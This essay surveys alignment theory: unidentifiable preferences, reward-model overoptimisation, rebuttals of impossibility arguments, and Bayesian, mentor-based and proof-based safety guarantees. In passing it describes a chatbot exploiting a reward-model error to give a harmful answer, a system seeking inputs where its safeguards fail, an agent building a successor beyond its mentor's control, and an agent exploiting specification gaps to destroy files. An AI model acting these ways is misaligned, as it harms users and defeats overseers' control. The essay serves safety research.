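A user who chats with a chatbot until three every morning may enjoy it and be acting sensibly, or she may want to sleep and keep failing to stop. Her behaviour is consistent with every possible reward function. This is because, for any reward function and any policy, some planner (a rule for turning reward functions into policies) turns that reward function into that policy. The planner can simply ignore the reward function and always return the same policy.

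More data can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the person's policy in every situation. In the no-free-lunch theorem, by contrast, a learner that had seen the label of every input would have nothing left to learn. The obstacle here is identifiability rather than sample complexity, because different answers imply exactly the same data. This can also lead to high regret. Using a theorem of Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy an AI system follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

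A preference for simple explanations, which helped so much with the 20-feature filter, does not solve this problem. One simple explanation combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that ignores reward. Another gives the person a reward of 1 for whatever she actually does and makes her a perfect maximiser of immediate reward. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner gives a third, in which she always does what she likes least. Each is only slightly longer than a description of her policy, and no explanation of the policy can be much shorter than that description. A realistic account of her wishes and weaknesses would be longer. Even if an observer found it, reversing its signs would give an account with the opposite goals that was about as long and fit her behaviour equally well.

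This step of the argument is partly informal, because the realistic account could be the shortest in a contrived description language. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions cannot come from observation. People seem to have them, since they often agree about when someone else is behaving irrationally.

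Methods that learn preferences from human choices depend on an assumption about how the two are related. A common one is that people choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so they usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. Suppose users choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 60 per cent of the time. Under this assumption, flattery adds ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, units of reward. A million more comparisons would make that estimate more precise, but would not show whether users want to be flattered or merely have a weakness for it.

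### A reward model that is accurate only on its data

Suppose the company accepts that assumption and trains a reward model to predict how highly people would rate an answer. It then trains the chatbot to produce answers the reward model scores highly. In 2025, Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model can have low error on its data and still lead to a policy with high regret.

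Suppose the true reward is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a harmful one, and the current chatbot gives one particular harmful answer once in a million times. The reward model scores every other answer correctly but gives this one a 2. Its average error on the chatbot's answers is only two millionths. But a chatbot trained to maximise the score will always give the harmful answer, because that answer has the highest score.

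The problem is a distribution shift that the training itself causes. *Learning Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, mentions a more general form of this pattern, in which a model may do well on its training loss and still act unsafely in a different setting.

A low enough error does rule this out. Suppose the current chatbot gives every possible answer with probability at least p, and the reward model's average error on its answers is e. The error on any single answer is then at most e/p. The highest-scoring answer can be worse than the best one only if the reward model overrates the first or underrates the second, so the regret is at most 2e/p. If p is one in a million, guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.01 requires an average error of at most five in a billion. For answers of a few hundred words, p is so small that no achievable error is low enough. Fluri and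 colleagues prove more generally that a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error some data distribution allows high regret.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. With the standard penalty, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(score/β), then rescales the probabilities so they sum to one. A larger β means a stronger penalty. In the example, the harmful answer scores one point more than the others. Its probability rises from one in a million to about 2 per cent with β = 0.1, and to 99.8 per cent with β = 0.05. A strong enough penalty therefore prevents the failure, but it also limits how much the chatbot can improve. Fluri and colleagues show that such penalties do not remove the problem in general.

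Such a failure is much easier to discover after training than to rule out beforehand. Before training, the company would need about three million answers from the chatbot to be 95 per cent sure of seeing the harmful one, whereas afterwards one answer is enough. The company can then label fresh answers from the new chatbot, correct the reward model and train again. This works only if people recognise the harmful answer when they see it and the new chatbot does nothing irreversible before they look.

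Some methods use no human ratings. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that when a language model trains on its own judgements, its error falls as 1/√n with n samples per round. They also prove that a single round can fail if the model starts out too unsure of its answers, and that the effect of a poor start fades exponentially over repeated rounds. Their guarantee assumes that the class of models contains the best one for the task. More importantly, the reward in their analysis is the logarithm of the probability that the model itself gives to an answer, so it contains no information about what people want. The result explains how a model can become more consistent, but a model that starts out confident in a harmful answer would become more confident in it.

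### General claims that alignment is infeasible

Yao (2025) goes much further in *The Alignment Trap*, arguing that nobody can make a capable AI system safe. He begins with an "enumeration paradox": we use machine learning because we cannot list all the rules of good behaviour, but to teach a machine those rules we would need examples that cover every case, which means listing them. The second step is mistaken, and would also rule out training a machine to recognise cats. The learner needs an assumption about the rule, not a complete list. For example, about 2,500 examples are enough to learn any "and" rule over 20 features, although the rule covers more than a million inputs, and nobody has to know the rule to label the examples.

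Yao adds five impossibility claims. The strongest is that checking whether a policy is safe on every possible input is coNP-complete, so no method can do it quickly for all policies unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The proof turns an arbitrary logical formula into a policy that is safe exactly when the formula is always true. The argument is sound, but it concerns the worst case among all possible policies. A developer has to check only one policy and can choose a design that is easy to check.

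Yao defends worst-case analysis by arguing that a capable system may search for the rare inputs on which its safeguards fail. This is a good reason to require safety on every input, but it does not show that the policy a developer has trained is among the hardest to check.

Yao extends the result to systems with a small permitted error rate, but only when that rate is below the smallest nonzero error rate a policy could have. With k yes/no features and equally common inputs, this threshold is 2^(−k). Yao says that society will demand a failure rate of at most one in a billion, but with 30 or more features 2^(−k) is lower than that, so the theorem no longer applies. The threshold falls as systems grow more complex, which is the opposite of what his argument needs. Testing for such a low failure rate still takes a very large number of samples, but that number does not grow with the complexity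 of the system.

Safe neural networks can occupy a positive volume in the space of possible weights, contrary to Yao's geometric claim that their volume is zero and that training will therefore never find one. If a filter's score is clearly above or below the threshold on every input, a small enough change to the weights alters none of its decisions, so any such safe filter is surrounded by a region of safe filters with positive volume. In Yao's own simulation, 186 of 50,000 random linear policies (0.372 per cent) had a hazard probability below his limit of 0.01. If the set of safe policies had zero volume, random sampling would almost surely have found none.

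Yao's other claims are weaker or less novel. A learner that sees only real cases does need on the order of 1/p samples to learn about a disaster of probability p, but a company can also write dangerous requests itself and ask experts to label them. Yao also argues that the rules of safety contain more information than any feasible network can store, because laws and taboos are numerous and arbitrary. This comparison is a conjecture, and a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights takes up as much space as more than two billion words of plain text. His last claim is that training for capability generally works against safety, because capability depends on broad patterns and safety on sharp exceptions. He supports this only with a verbal argument, so it would have to be tested on a given system.

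In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) finds that most of the problems he examines from moral theories, such as finding the plan with the best consequences, take too much computing time to solve perfectly. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, but this standard requires a perfect solution to every instance, which people do not achieve either. His introductory example is a salad bar with 30 ingredients whose flavours interact. There are more than a billion possible salads, and imagining one per second would take 34 years. Picking each ingredient that tastes good by itself takes seconds and often gives a decent salad.

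In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) treats alignment as a process in which people and AI systems exchange messages until they approximately agree about several objectives. He assumes ideal agents, reasoning that anything inefficient even for them should be avoided with real systems that malfunction or do not cooperate. In the worst case, the communication the agents need grows with the number of objectives and agents, however rational the agents are and however much computing power they have. Agents with unlimited computing power can reach agreement, but the time his method takes is proportional to the number of possible situations, which grows exponentially with the number of features.

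The lower bound applies only when the objectives are largely unrelated. If a hundred objectives were all versions of one, agreement about that one would bring agreement about the rest. Language models have also already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so they do not have to learn each objective separately from messages. Nobody has shown how far this reduces the communication needed, and the bound remains a good reason not to aim for agreement about every human value at once.

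### Replacing data with assumptions

A guarantee needs assumptions, so some researchers try to state them explicitly and build a safety mechanism on them. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed one such mechanism in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* The mechanism starts with a list of hypotheses about the world, each with a prior probability, and updates these probabilities as data arrive. Before an action, it estimates the probability of harm under each hypothesis that is still plausible, and blocks the action if any of these estimates is too high.

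A hypothesis counts as plausible if its updated probability is at least δw, where w is the prior probability of the true hypothesis. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true hypothesis remains plausible however long the process runs, whether or not the data are independent. The proof uses the reciprocal of the true hypothesis's updated probability. This reciprocal starts at 1/w, and its expected value never rises because the data come from the true hypothesis. By a version of Markov's inequality for whole sequences, the chance that it ever exceeds 1/(δw) is at most δ. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm is never higher than the highest estimate from any plausible hypothesis.

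With 1,000 equally likely hypotheses and δ = 0.05, any hypothesis with a probability of at least 0.00005 can block an action. All of them can at first, so the agent may be able to do very little. In Kosoy's two environments, one hypothesis would block command a and the other command b, so the agent would need a mentor or some other source of evidence to get started. A longer list is more likely to include the truth, but it lowers w and so lets more hypotheses block actions. If the truth is missing from the list, the guarantee fails completely, because a disastrous command could be harmless under every listed hypothesis.

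*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) combines Bayesian reasoning with mentors. Its agent is a cautious variant of AIXI, an idealised agent that plans with Solomonoff's mixture of all computer programs. Its hypotheses therefore include everything a program could describe, but no computer can run the agent. The first time a specified bad event occurs, the agent hands control to a mentor, who can shut it down. The safety guarantee assumes that no mentor causes the bad event, even after taking over partway through something the agent began. If the agent has already built a successor, the mentor may be unable to stop the successor.

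*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes using proofs instead of probabilities over hypotheses. It calls for three components: a world model that describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification within the world model. For the company's agent, the world model might describe a customer's file system, and the specification might forbid deleting any file that has no backup. A proof would cover every command the agent could issue, including those too rare to appear in billions of tests.

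Such a proof is only as good as the world model and the specification. If the world model leaves out a shared network drive, the agent could delete somebody else's files without violating anything in the proof. If the specification mentions deleting but not overwriting, the agent could destroy a file by saving an empty one under the same name. The proof can't establish that the world model is accurate, and showing by observation alone that it goes wrong less than once in a billion commands would again take billions of observations. The company needs fewer observations if engineers wrote the file system and know its rules, but no comparable set of known rules describes how a customer will react to an answer.
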